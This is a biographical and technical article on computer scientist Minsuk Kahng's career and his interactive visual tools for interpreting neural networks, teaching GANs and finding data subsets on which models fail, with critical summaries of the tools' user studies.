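# Minsuk Kahng: career and work on visual tools for understanding and evaluating AI models

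## Education, posts and awards

Minsuk Kahng (강민석) is a computer scientist who builds interactive visual tools for examining machine-learning models. Some show what happens inside a model, others find the kinds of data it gets wrong, and the most recent help people judge chatbot answers. Kahng is an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering at Yonsei University in Seoul, where he co-leads the Human-Data Interaction Lab. He joined Yonsei from Google. Before that, he taught at Oregon State University and earned a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. Georgia Tech documents from 2018 give his name as Minsuk (Brian) Kahng.

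### Some terms

Kahng works in visual analytics, the analysis of data or models through interactive graphics that a person can filter, sort and query. For example, someone who notices an odd bar in a chart can click on it to read the individual records it represents.

A phone app that sorts holiday photographs into people, pets and landscapes can illustrate most of the other vocabulary. Each photograph is an instance, meaning one example that the model receives. The photographs taken at night form a subset, a group of instances that share a property (other researchers call this a "slice" or "subgroup"). Subsets matter because an average can hide poor results on one of them. Suppose the app sorts 1,000 photographs, 900 from daytime and 100 from night, and gets 890 of the daytime ones right but only 50 of the night ones. Its overall accuracy is 94 percent, but it gets half the night photographs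 wrong.

The model inside such an app is typically a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, weights the numbers it receives from the previous layer, adds them up and outputs a single number, called its activation for a given photograph. A neuron might have high activations for photographs with fur and low ones for everything else, though few neurons in real networks follow such a clear pattern.

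A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained on a large amount of text that generates responses to prompts. ChatGPT runs on one. For an LLM, an instance is a prompt, such as a question, and there is often no single correct answer to check the response against. An engineer can count the photographs that an app puts in the wrong folder, but two people may reasonably disagree about which of two essays is better.

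### Seoul National University and Georgia Tech

Kahng's first two degrees are from Seoul National University: a bachelor's in electrical and computer engineering (2005–2009), with a scholarship from the Korea Student Aid Foundation, and a master's in computer science and engineering (2009–2011). The master's thesis, under Sang-goo Lee, was called "Context-Aware Recommendation using Learning-to-Rank". A recommendation system picks out items, such as songs or films, that a particular user will probably like. A context-aware one also considers circumstances such as the time of day or the user's location. Learning-to-rank means training the model to put the items in the right order, which matters more to the user than each item's exact score. This is a standard machine-learning topic, and the title doesn't mention visualization.

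Kahng turned towards research on people and graphics in Atlanta, where he began his PhD at Georgia Tech in 2013 under Duen Horng (Polo) Chau, who had joined the university the year before. Chau's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University was titled "Data Mining Meets HCI", where HCI stands for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Kahng's doctorate combined the same two interests and focused on how people make sense of machine-learning models.

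During the doctorate, Kahng spent the summers of 2015 and 2016 as a research intern in Facebook's applied machine-learning group in Menlo Park, California. In the summer of 2017, Kahng was a software engineering intern in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research divisions. The internship was on the People + AI Research (PAIR) team, which studies and builds tools for how people work with AI. According to the 2019 notice for Kahng's seminar back at Seoul National University, *Human-Centered AI through Visual Data Analytics*, Facebook deployed two tools from the doctoral work, ActiVis and MLCube, and a third, GAN Lab, was a collaboration with Google Brain.

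By October 2018, Kahng had a thesis plan to defend. Georgia Tech's *PhD Proposal by Minsuk Brian Kahng* (2018) lists five committee members: Chau, Sham Navathe and Alex Endert from Georgia Tech, and Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, both senior staff research scientists at Google. Two industry researchers is a lot for a doctoral committee, and it suits a thesis that relied heavily on models and engineers inside companies. Kahng completed the degree in 2019 with a dissertation called "Human-Centered AI through Scalable Visual Data Analytics".

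Kahng's doctorate from Georgia Tech is in Computer Science, although he worked in the School of Computational Science and Engineering (CSE), which was Chau's school and is separate from the School of Computer Science. Georgia Tech's *CSE Ph.D. Students Claim Three Prestigious Fellowships* (2018) therefore calls him a CSE PhD student. The notice of his thesis proposal lists him as a "Computer Science PhD Student" above the CSE address, and in the student profile *Minsuk Kahng* he wrote of being a candidate in Computer Science. The best evidence is probably the alumni list of the Polo Club of Data Science, Chau's research group, because it distinguishes between the two degrees. Kahng has "CS PhD" under his name, while Fred Hohman, a student of Chau's in the same years, has "CSE PhD".

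### Oregon State, Google and Yonsei

Kahng's first faculty post was as an assistant professor of computer science in the School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at Oregon State University in Corvallis. He dates the post from 2019, but a July 2019 seminar notice describes him as a doctoral candidate due to start in January 2020. The courses and advisees he lists at Oregon State all date from 2020 or later, which fits the notice. Most likely, he was appointed in 2019 and started work in January 2020.

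Kahng held the post until 2022, teaching human-computer interaction, visual analytics and a course on data visualization for machine learning, and advising three doctoral students, four master's students and four undergraduates. During these years, Kahng's research moved from the inner workings of neural networks towards the subsets of data on which models fail. One of the doctoral students, Eric Slyman, continued that work after Kahng left for industry and completed a doctorate in 2025.

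In 2022 Kahng returned to PAIR, this time as a full-time researcher in Google's Atlanta office. He stayed until 2025, and his last title was Senior Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which PAIR was part of by then. He worked mostly on tools for evaluating LLMs and for examining their input and output text.

Kahng has written that he left Google DeepMind and started a faculty job in South Korea in 2025, and he was teaching at Yonsei in the spring semester of that year. Google Research's staff page *Minsuk Kahng* and the Polo Club's alumni list still describe him as a research scientist in PAIR, but both are out of date, even though the Polo Club page has news from as late as November 2025. The newest paper on the Google page is from 2024, as expected if nobody has edited the page since he left.

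Kahng's post at Yonsei is current as of late 2026. He is one of three faculty members in the Human-Data Interaction Lab, with Dae Hyun Kim and Bongshin Lee. The lab's *Team* page lists all three as "Professor", although Kahng's rank is assistant professor. The lab, whose latest news is from September 2026, is part of the university's computer science department and works on data visualization, collaboration between people and AI, and making data accessible to people with different abilities and devices. Its profile of Kahng includes four papers at 2026 conferences, and on two of them all of his co-authors are his students and interns at Yonsei.

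His courses there have included data visualization, an undergraduate AI design project, and responsible AI, which covers how AI systems cause harm and what their makers can do about it. He has also been a publication chair of IEEE VIS, the main academic conference on visualization, for the 2024 to 2026 meetings. Several of his papers appeared at the conference, including the full account of LLM Comparator, the best known of the Google tools.

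### Awards

Kahng won a first research prize in 2011, before moving to Georgia Tech. It was a best paper award at the workshop for doctoral students of CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management.

Two fellowships then paid for much of the doctorate. From 2014 to 2017, Kahng held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation, the US government agency that funds basic research. The agency gives these fellowships to students near the start of a research degree and does not tie the money to a particular project. Kahng then held a Google PhD Fellowship for 2018–2019. Google had set up that programme in 2009 for graduate students doing exceptional research in computer science and neighbouring fields. Georgia Tech described Kahng's winning topic as interactive and visual tools that help people explore, interpret and engage with machine-learning systems. Both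 awards are good evidence that reviewers thought highly of Kahng and his plans, but studies of the tools themselves are much better evidence of whether the tools work.

*Announcing the 2018 Google PhD Fellows*, by Google programme manager Susie Kim (2018), lists Kahng among 39 fellows from North America, Europe and the Middle East. He was one of three in human-computer interaction, along with Gierad Laput of Carnegie Mellon and Mike Schaekermann of the University of Waterloo in Canada. Georgia Tech's news item, published two weeks later, gave the same numbers but described the 39 as recipients in North America and the three as "in the nation". Eleven of the 39 were at universities in Europe or Israel, so the award was, if anything, a little more selective than the university claimed.

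Also in 2018, Georgia Tech's School of Computer Science named Kahng its graduate teaching assistant of the year, the only teaching award on the list. That same year, he and his collaborators released GAN Lab, a tool for people learning how a difficult kind of neural network behaves.

Kahng lists an honorable mention for the 2018 best paper of *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* (TiiS), without naming the paper. The Polo Club's project list and Chau's own page both list that award under Chronodes, a tool for the visual exploration of mobile health data that Kahng co-authored with several others. Chau dates the award to 2018, the prize year in its name, while Kahng dates it to 2020, presumably when the journal announced it. Chronodes differs a little from the rest of Kahng's work because its users are trying to understand people's health records rather than a model, but it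 draws on much the same skill of helping someone find a meaningful group in a mass of data too large to read.

In 2021, when Kahng was at Oregon State, Georgia Tech's College of Computing gave him its Dissertation Award for his 2019 thesis. The award covers the whole college, which includes Computer Science, CSE and the School of Interactive Computing. That year he was also a finalist for a research award from Facebook, whose engineers had been among the first users of his tools.

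## Doctoral work on seeing inside neural networks

Kahng's doctoral research grew out of his master's work on recommendation systems. He told Georgia Tech in September 2018 that he found it "equally as important to explain how such a system works" as to get results from it. He wanted people to be able to interpret what was happening inside a model and then change it themselves.

A survey by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) described two groups who need such explanations. Developers struggle to work out why a model gets particular cases wrong. People who rely on a model for important decisions may doubt it if it comes with no explanation, or may find the explanation baffling. The two best-known tools from Kahng's doctoral work were for developers and for a third group, people still learning how neural networks work.

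### The thesis

In the abstract in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Minsuk Brian Kahng* (2019), Kahng argues that people can understand a model better if they can visually explore how large sets of input data affect the model and its results. He says these tools should be interactive, easy to learn and able to handle very large datasets.

The thesis had three parts. One was about helping engineers interpret large models, with ActiVis as the main example. Another covered tools for comparing groups of data, including MLCube and FairVis. The last was about learning through experiment, with GAN Lab as the main example, and also included ETable, a tool for browsing raw datasets.

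Kahng was due to defend the thesis on 8 October 2019 before the same committee that had considered his proposal. Three of its five members, Chau, Wattenberg and Viégas, had worked on GAN Lab with him. The plan had changed a little since the proposal, as Georgia Tech's earlier listing put GAN Lab first and did not mention FairVis. The 2018 abstract also included the aim of helping people trust models more confidently. Kahng left that aim out of the 2019 version, which seems wise, since a good explanation of a bad model should reduce trust in it.

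### How ActiVis works

ActiVis displays neuron activations in large models like those Facebook trains for its products. Kahng began the project in April 2016 with Chau and two Facebook employees, Pierre Andrews and Aditya Kalro. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes design sessions with over 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists, who helped shape the tool over the following year.

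These people had two ways of checking a model. Some followed individual instances they knew well, which is easy when the instance is a sentence but hard when it is a list of thousands of numbers. Others preferred to look at subsets, such as all articles on one topic. The team wanted users to be able to compare instances and subsets in a single display.

The authors demonstrate the result with an invented user called Susan. She has trained a network to sort questions from a public collection of 5,500 into six categories, based on the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a description.

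ActiVis first shows Susan a graph of the model, with the input on the left, the output on the right, and the operations and data in between. Graphs of industrial models often have more than 100 nodes, so she can zoom in and pick one. She clicks on the last hidden layer, the final layer before the output, because in her experience it has the most to do with how well a model performs.

A matrix of neuron activations then appears, with a column for each neuron and a row for each instance or subset. Darker circles mean higher activations. The matrix starts with one row for each of the six categories. Susan's rows look quite different from one another, which is encouraging because it suggests the network responds differently to different kinds of question.

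A two-dimensional projection next to the matrix shows every question as a dot coloured by its true category. A technique called t-SNE places questions with similar activations close together. This view is less encouraging than the matrix because the colours overlap.

Susan turns to a panel that separates the model's right and wrong predictions. Each question is a small square, with the correctly classified ones on the left and the mistakes on the right, and the border colour shows which category the model chose. The model has labelled many number questions as requests for descriptions. She reads them and finds that they often begin with "What is". People usually ask for a description that way, but the answer to "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" is a number.

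Susan adds two correctly classified questions and two misclassified ones to the matrix, and their activations are very different. Then she groups all the questions that begin with "What is" and adds the group as another row. She sees no clear pattern in its activations. She concludes that the model may not have learned to distinguish the different uses of "What is", so she decides to train new versions, for example with longer runs of words as input.

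Her finding about the wording is well supported, since she can read the misclassified questions herself. The inference from the scattered row is weaker, because the subset mixes questions whose answers are descriptions with questions whose answers are numbers, so its average would look blurred even if the model separated the two perfectly. A better test would be to split the subset by true category and compare the rows, which ActiVis also allows.

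### Averaging the activations

Each subset's row in the matrix is an average, and ActiVis computes all the averages with one matrix multiplication. It uses two tables. S has a row for each instance and a column for each subset, with a 1 where the instance belongs to the subset and a 0 where it doesn't. A has a row for each instance and a column for each neuron, and contains the activations. ActiVis swaps the rows and columns of S (transposes it) and multiplies the result by A. The product, SᵀA, has a row for each subset and a column for each neuron, and each entry is the total of that neuron's activations over the subset. Dividing each row by the size of its subset turns the totals into averages.

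Take three questions and a layer of two neurons. The first two questions begin with "What is" and have activations (0.2, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.7). The third begins differently and has activations (0.8, 0.1). The "What is" column of S is therefore 1, 1, 0, and the multiplication gives

1 × (0.2, 0.9) + 1 × (0.4, 0.7) + 0 × (0.8, 0.1) = (0.6, 1.6).

The subset contains two questions, so its row in the matrix is (0.3, 0.8).

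The computation ActiVis does grows in proportion to the number of instances and, according to Kahng and colleagues, takes roughly as long as testing the model. They tried ActiVis on a dataset with 5 million training instances and reported that it could handle billions. To help with large datasets, ActiVis computes activations only for the layers that a developer or user selects, and it displays a sample of around 1,000 instances, to which users can add examples of their own.

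Averages can hide differences between the questions in a subset. Two questions with activations (0.0, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.0) would also average to (0.3, 0.8), although the network responds to them very differently. During the design work, one Facebook researcher asked for more detail than the average. The team first tried adding statistics for each neuron, such as the variance, but other researchers warned that these could mislead because they might miss patterns involving many neurons. The team addressed this with the projection. When a user points at a row of the matrix, ActiVis highlights that subset's dots in the projection, so the user can see whether they are close together or spread out.

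The projection is only a partial answer. Reducing a hundred activations to two coordinates loses information, and in a t-SNE picture the distance between two well-separated clusters may mean little. But the projection uses all the neurons in a layer at once, which is an advantage. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, an article about a related way of picturing activations, points out that neurons don't work in isolation. A dark circle in a single column of the ActiVis matrix is a reason to look further, but on its own it is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

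### Evidence from Facebook

Facebook deployed ActiVis on FBLearner Flow, its internal platform for training models. A developer had to add only three function calls to a model's code, and colleagues could then open the visualization from a link without writing code.

Chau's website describes the platform, not ActiVis itself, as "used by 25% engineers". The figure matches one from 2016, the year the ActiVis project began, when Facebook's *Introducing FBLearner Flow* reported that more than 25 percent of the company's engineering team used the platform. It is unknown how many people used ActiVis.

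The most detailed account of ActiVis in use comes from three case studies with two software engineers and a data scientist, identified by the pseudonyms Bob, Dave and Carol. The team spent 60 minutes with each participant, using the first 20 to ask about their usual work. After an introduction to ActiVis, the participants explored their own models and data while thinking aloud.

Bob and Dave were building models to detect what a person wants, such as transport when someone writes "I need a ride". Both already kept sets of test sentences and liked being able to compare them with other instances. Bob first used the graph to see how the model handled convolution (calculations over short runs of neighbouring words). He then found that some words he had expected to produce high activations did not. Carol noticed that some texts with very different content produced surprisingly similar activations,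 and that some neurons did not respond at all. She suspected that different training settings would help and decided to change them.

This is decent evidence that people with relevant experience could use ActiVis on real work and get ideas from it, but weak evidence that their models improved. No control group did the same job with Facebook's existing tools, and nobody measured the models' accuracy before and after. All three participants worked with text. The paper does describe a user, Alice, whose models improve after she notices many inactive neurons and trains smaller networks, but she is a composite the authors based on conversations with Facebook staff.

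Kahng and his co-authors planned a long-term study of how ActiVis affected the company's machine-learning work, including how it might inform training. They do not appear to have published one, which is a pity because cases like Carol's needed a follow-up.

Other researchers still thought well of the paper. Chau records that it went to the 2018 meeting of SIGGRAPH, a major computer graphics conference, as the top paper from the previous year's IEEE visual analytics conference. The work also led to a patent application, according to Oregon State University's notice for a talk by Kahng, *Human-Centered AI through Scalable Visual Data Analytics*.

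### How GAN Lab works

Unlike ActiVis, which is for people who already train models, GAN Lab is for people who want to learn how one kind of model, the generative adversarial network (GAN), works. GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, became popular for producing realistic images, such as faces of people who don't exist. Kahng built GAN Lab with Chau and three people at Google Brain: Nikhil Thorat, Viégas and Wattenberg. They released it in September 2018.

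A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into fake data, and the discriminator estimates the probability that each item in a mixture of real and fake data is real. Goodfellow compared the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. As the police get better at detecting forgeries, the counterfeiter has to make better ones, which the police must then learn to detect.

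Kahng, Thorat and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Lab*, give a simplified version of the mathematics. Write D(x) for the discriminator's output on a real item x, and D(G(z)) for its output on the fake item that the generator makes from random numbers z. Training adjusts the discriminator to make

D(x) + (1 − D(G(z)))

as large as possible, and adjusts the generator to make the second part, 1 − D(G(z)), as small as possible. If the discriminator gives a real item 0.9 and a fake one 0.2, the total is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, close to the maximum of 2. Suppose a round of generator training then produces a better fake that scores 0.6. The second part falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the total drops to 1.3, and it is the discriminator's turn to train again. If the fakes eventually match the real data, the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 for everything. (GANs often use the logarithms of these probabilities, and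 GAN Lab offers that version among its options.)

In GAN Lab, the data are points on a flat surface. The user chooses a shape for the real points, such as a ring or two separate clusters, or draws one with the mouse. Real points are green and fake ones are purple. The background is green where the discriminator rates points as probably real and purple where it rates them as probably fake. Short pink lines show which way each fake point will move when the generator next trains. As the two networks approach a balance, the background fades to grey.

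Users can run training at full speed or in steps. One button trains both networks once, and two others train only the generator or only the discriminator. A slow-motion mode divides each network's turn into five stages: run the generator, run the discriminator, calculate the error, calculate the direction of change, and update the network.

Training one network at a time is probably the most instructive thing to try. If the user repeatedly trains only the generator, the fake points, shown in purple, move towards the real ones and then overshoot, because they are heading for the green parts of a background that is now out of date. If the user trains only the discriminator, the points stay still and the background changes. Alternating between the two brings the fake points into the right shape. A textbook diagram can't easily show why the networks need to take turns.

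GAN Lab can also show training going wrong. In one example, the real data form three clusters, but the fake points all collapse into a single spot. This is mode collapse, a well-known fault in which a generator produces very little variety. The authors' imagined user sees mode collapse more often with larger networks.

All the training happens in the user's browser, using TensorFlow.js, a Google library on which Thorat was a lead developer. The team therefore didn't need to pay for a powerful server to support thousands of simultaneous users, and users didn't need to install anything. The design took 11 months. An early version had all the controls but no diagram of the model, and even machine-learning experts found it hard to follow.

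Each data point in GAN Lab has only two coordinates, while a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. Kahng and colleagues argue that the basic lessons about training carry over to images, but they call it an open research problem whether behaviours such as mode collapse would reproduce easily with images. A change of setting that fixes mode collapse in GAN Lab may therefore not work on photographs.

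### What people learned from GAN Lab

By October 2018, about a month after its release, more than 18,000 people from 119 countries had used GAN Lab, according to Georgia Tech. The figure was over 30,000 people from 140 countries in the notice for Kahng's talk at Oregon State University, and over 70,000 from more than 160 countries in the notice for his defence in autumn 2019.

The latest count, from Kahng and Chau's *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?* (2020), is more than 130,000 people from over 180 countries by 12 July 2020. Kahng and Chau wanted to know what these visitors did and whether the tool helped them learn.

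For the first part of the study, they watched six people use GAN Lab over video calls lasting about 50 minutes. Five were PhD students who had taken a course on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), and the sixth was an undergraduate with research experience. All received a five-minute introduction to GANs and a five-minute tutorial on the tool. After using it, participants rated it from 1 to 7. It averaged 6.3 for ease of use and 6.5 for helping them understand what makes up a GAN. The lowest score, 5.5, was for helping them understand the generator, even though the team had built several features to explain it. Participants who knew less about GANs were sometimes unsure what to try and needed more guidance.

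The second part used 20 weeks of anonymous records from the website in 2019, covering 6,828 people who clicked at least once. Kahng and Chau concentrated on the 1,239 who clicked at least 25 times, so the percentages below describe roughly the most active fifth of these users.

| What they did at least once | Share of the 1,239 active users |
|---|---|
| Trained a GAN on another ready-made shape | 88% |
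| Drew their own shape and trained a GAN on it | 56% |
| Changed settings such as the learning rate during training | 27% |
| Used the slow-motion mode | 26% |
| Trained one network while freezing the other | 22% |

Many of these people did more than press the play button, but only about one in five tried freezing one of the two networks, the experiment that best shows how the networks depend on each other. Some visitors left while larger models were still training, which the volunteers on a video call could hardly do.

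Neither part measured understanding, because the six participants judged their own learning and a click shows only that someone used a feature. Kahng and Chau acknowledge this gap. Earlier researchers had tested students before and after they used visualizations of simple algorithms, asking, for example, what the next step would be. Such questions are harder to write for a GAN because its training involves chance. Kahng and Chau suggested, among other things, checking whether learners could go on to build a working GAN themselves.

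An outside comparison was less favorable to GAN Lab. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026), in *NeuroViz*, asked 31 graduate students in computer science and data science to try seven visualization tools for five to seven minutes each. GAN Lab came sixth, with 64.92 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire where scores above 68 are better than average. CNN Explainer and Transformer Explainer, two later teaching tools from Chau's group, scored less than two points higher. NeuroViz, the researchers' own tool, came first with 80.97.

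The researchers had an obvious stake in that result, and they were mainly interested in how well tools show the training of ordinary networks, which GAN Lab was never meant to teach. A few minutes is also very little time to understand a GAN. Even so, the lower score fits what Kahng and Chau had seen themselves. Their six volunteers liked the tool much more, but they had a tutorial first and could ask questions while using it.

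## Finding the groups of data on which a model fails

ActiVis let engineers compare what a network does with different subsets of their data. In other work from his doctoral years, Kahng used subsets to look for the kinds of data that a model gets wrong.

High overall accuracy can hide a group on which a model does poorly, as it did for the photo app that struggled at night. If a model is right on 95 percent of 900 instances from one group and 55 percent of 100 instances from another, it gets 855 + 55 = 910 of the 1,000 right, for an overall accuracy of 91 percent.

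The overall figure can also mislead someone choosing between two models. If a new version gets 96 percent of the larger group right and only 50 percent of the smaller one, it gets 864 + 50 = 914 right in total. Overall accuracy has risen to 91.4 percent, so an engineer who looks only at that figure will pick the new model even though it does worse on a tenth of the data.

### Subsets that a user defines

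In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Results using Data Cube Analysis* (2016), Kahng, Fang and Chau presented MLCube as a "happy medium" between a single accuracy figure and reading instances one by one. The user defines a subset with a condition, such as "the advertisement's title contains 'car'", and MLCube calculates the subset's size and the accuracy of one or two models on it. To keep this fast, it calculates many of the totals in advance, for combinations of up to four conditions. A grid of circles compares two models on every pair of conditions. Larger circles represent larger subsets, and colours show which model does better.

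In the paper's example, an imagined engineer called Jane uses a model to predict which search advertisements people will click. She notices that it does distinctly worse on age group 0. Her code had recorded missing ages as 0 and treated the 0 as a number, as if these users were younger than everyone else. She decides to treat age group as a set of categories instead.

Facebook deployed MLCube, but the paper described work in progress and included no user study. Kahng and his colleagues planned to run user studies and to develop a way of ranking the most interesting subsets. A ranking would have helped with the main difficulty in this kind of work: people tend to find only the groups they think to look for. Jane saw her problem because age was already on the screen. An algorithm can search more widely, but it may return a group with many errors and no clear meaning, such as 40 photographs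 with nothing obvious in common. Kahng's later tools are meant to address both problems by having an algorithm propose groups and a person judge and refine them.

### Suggesting groups to check for unfairness

*FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019), another Georgia Tech project, is meant for finding models that work less well for some groups of people than for others. It was a response to Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial systems that guess gender from photographs of faces. The systems were about 90 percent accurate overall and almost perfect on lighter-skinned men, but accuracy on darker-skinned women was as low as 65 percent. The largest gaps appeared only when the researchers compared groups defined by both sex and skin colour.

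Nobody can check every such combination by hand. Ten yes/no features define 59,048 groups if a group can require a yes or a no on each feature, or ignore that feature. FairVis lets users define the groups they already worry about, and it suggests others.

To make its suggestions, it first uses a standard method called K-means to sort people into K clusters with similar characteristics. The user chooses K, and a smaller K gives larger, vaguer groups. FairVis then describes each cluster by the features on which its members are most alike. It measures this with entropy:

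S = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the cluster with a particular value of a feature, and the sum covers all the values. If 99 of a cluster's 100 members are men, the entropy for sex is about 0.06 (using natural logarithms). If half are men, it is 0.69. FairVis lists the features with the lowest entropy first, so the user can quickly see that the cluster with 99 men is nearly all male. Finally, the user sorts the clusters by a measure of performance to bring the worst to the top.

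FairVis offers ten measures, and the choice among them matters because an imperfect model can't satisfy three standard definitions of fairness at once when an outcome is more common in one group than another.

Cabrera and colleagues demonstrated FairVis on two public datasets. The first came from COMPAS, a system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS had rated as risky 43 percent of the African-American men who were not arrested again within two years, compared with about 29 percent of all defendants who were not arrested again in that time. The news organisation ProPublica had already reported this bias, so the example was mainly a check on FairVis.

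FairVis also suggested a less expected group of 249 people, mostly white women facing felony charges, with a rate of 39 percent. This finding is less reliable because only about 137 of them did not reoffend, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, and because sorting many groups from worst to best will turn up some that look bad by chance.

The second example, about predicting income, makes a better case for suggesting groups. The model was 85 percent accurate overall and almost ten percentage points more accurate on women than on men, but it was only about 71 percent accurate on a suggested group made up mainly of married women. Someone who checked accuracy by sex alone would have focused on men and missed this group.

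Cabrera and colleagues did not test FairVis with users, and they left it to future work to check whether its suggestions match the groups people consider important. K-means clusters the data without using the model's errors, so a failing group could be scattered across several clusters and never stand out. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) describes FairVis as a tool for practitioners who already understand where bias might emerge. That description fits the COMPAS example well, but the income example less well.

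### The laboratory at Oregon State

FairVis needs a table with columns such as sex and race, which a folder of photographs doesn't have. Kahng took up this problem with his students at Oregon State. Donald (Donny) Bertucci led DendroMap as an undergraduate, and four of his coauthors were Kahng's master's or doctoral students. Eric Slyman led VLSlice as a doctoral student, working with Kahng and Stefan Lee, also of Oregon State. Kahng's courses on visual analytics and on data visualization for machine learning covered closely related subjects.

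The National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA, Google and Facebook funded this work. The US Department of Agriculture and the AI laboratory of NAVER, a South Korean internet company, also supported DendroMap.

Kahng described his aims in two talks at Oregon State University. In the first, *AI Seminar*, he spoke of making AI more interpretable and accessible so that people could use it "more effectively", and of designing interactive systems that would let non-experts build models. In a later public talk, *Visual Analytics for Machine Learning Interpretability*, he put more emphasis on practitioners and included fairness auditing and debugging among the uses of his tools. He now wanted people to use AI systems "more confidently", which is close to the aim he had left out of his final thesis abstract. In the later VLSlice study, some people felt sure of a wrong conclusion.

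### Photographs without labels

Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues (2022), in *DendroMap*, grouped photographs by the activations they produce in a neural network. The method starts with each photograph in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until one group remains. DendroMap draws the resulting tree of merges as nested rectangles filled with sample photographs, with more space for larger groups. It shows eight groups at first, and clicking on one reveals the smaller groups inside.

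Each rectangle also displays the model's accuracy, so a user can follow poor results down the tree. An imagined engineer named Dave finds that the group with the lowest accuracy, 57 percent, consists mostly of human faces. Looking closer, he suspects that the model can tell male from female faces but confuses adults with children. He decides to collect more pictures of men, women, boys and girls.

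The researchers tested DendroMap with 20 students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Each student did seven tasks twice, on different images, once with DendroMap and once with a grid of photographs arranged by t-SNE, the technique behind the projection in ActiVis.

The students rated DendroMap higher on eight of ten questions. Two of the differences were significant at the 5 percent level: usefulness for detailed analysis (6.05 against 5.15 out of 7) and wanting to use the tool again (6.65 against 5.80).

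However, they did not perform much better with it. Their speed did not differ significantly on any task. When students sorted 40 image classes into four groups, their groups covered more of the classes with DendroMap (82 percent against 73) but also overlapped more, and neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level. When asked to find a wrongly labelled image, 15 of the 20 made a reasonable choice with DendroMap and 12 did with the grid. No task involved finding a group on which the model did badly. The closest task was to find groups with high accuracy, so the study provides little evidence on whether DendroMap helps people find failures.

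*VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) goes further by not requiring correct answers. It examines CLIP, a vision-and-language model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Image search can rely on such scores, so if CLIP gives men higher scores for "CEO", a search for chief executives may return mostly men. VLSlice looks for groups of images that CLIP scores similarly for a caption like this.

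The user begins with two captions, such as "A photo of a person" and "A photo of a CEO". VLSlice takes the images that best fit the first caption (3,000 in the study, from a collection of 8.1 million) and ranks them by how well they fit each caption. An image's score is its percentile for "CEO" minus its percentile for "person". A photograph at the 85th percentile for "CEO" and the 60th for "person" scores 0.25, which means CLIP matches it to "CEO" more strongly than its match to "person" would explain.

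VLSlice then clusters images that look alike and have similar scores. The user browses the clusters, picks a theme, such as men in suits, and starts a group. To extend it, the user can ask for similar clusters or for "counterfactual" ones, which look similar but have scores of the opposite sign. For example, a user collecting images of people in glasses might have gathered only men with positive scores, and the counterfactual clusters would show women in glasses with negative scores. A chart plots every image's score against its similarity to the group. A steady slope suggests that the pattern extends beyond the images the user chose. However, this is not a fully independent check, because CLIP itself measures the similarity.

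Slyman and colleagues randomly assigned 22 people trained in AI to either VLSlice or ListSort, which lists the same images sorted by score. Participants had 15 minutes to find groups for "CEO" and another 15 for "nice house". To measure how coherent the groups were, the researchers added images that didn't belong and asked annotators to spot them, which is easier when a group has a clear theme.

| Average per participant | CEO: ListSort | CEO: VLSlice | House: ListSort | House: VLSlice |
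|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups found | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Images collected | 107 | 141 | 87 | 211 |
| Coherence (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Relevant images missed | 90 | 54 | 41 | 70 |

Across both tasks combined, the gains in images collected and coherence were statistically significant, but the differences in the number of groups and missed images were not. In the house task, VLSlice users missed more images.

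Users of the two tools also found different kinds of themes. In the CEO task, 62 percent of the themes that VLSlice users found involved gendered features, skin tone or age, compared with 34 percent of those that ListSort users found. ListSort users sometimes settled for themes such as "blurry" or "black and white".

ListSort users still rated the coherence of their groups at 5.09 out of 7, close to the 5.64 VLSlice users gave theirs. Many ListSort users named a group "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. One VLSlice user made the same mistake at first, but noticed it while exploring further and looked for women's formal clothes as a second group.

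### People, algorithms or both

The VLSlice study is good evidence that people do better with clustering and guided search than with a sorted list. It can't show which feature helped, because ListSort, the sorted-list tool, lacked all of them. Nobody in the study worked from an algorithm's results alone, so it also can't show how VLSlice compares with that approach.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested that last case in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. Cabrera had also led the FairVis project. The team showed 15 computer science students groups of images on which a model often failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe where it was failing. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on a sample of images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. Of the descriptions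 they could check, 73 percent were correct for groups from an algorithm called Domino, 49 percent for groups from a second algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35 percent for a random selection of the model's errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant.

Descriptions of groups with a clear theme were no more likely to be correct. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in an algorithm's group, it was correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms search for errors. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 stop signs in snow. If an algorithm puts those ten in a group, the group will be very coherent and anyone who sees it will blame the snow, although the model gets 90 percent of snowy signs right.

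This weakens the VLSlice result a little, because coherence was one of its two significant gains. But VLSlice's counterfactual search partly answers the objection by showing users similar images that the model treats differently. Johnson and colleagues recommended this kind of counter-evidence and cited DendroMap when they called for more interactive tools.

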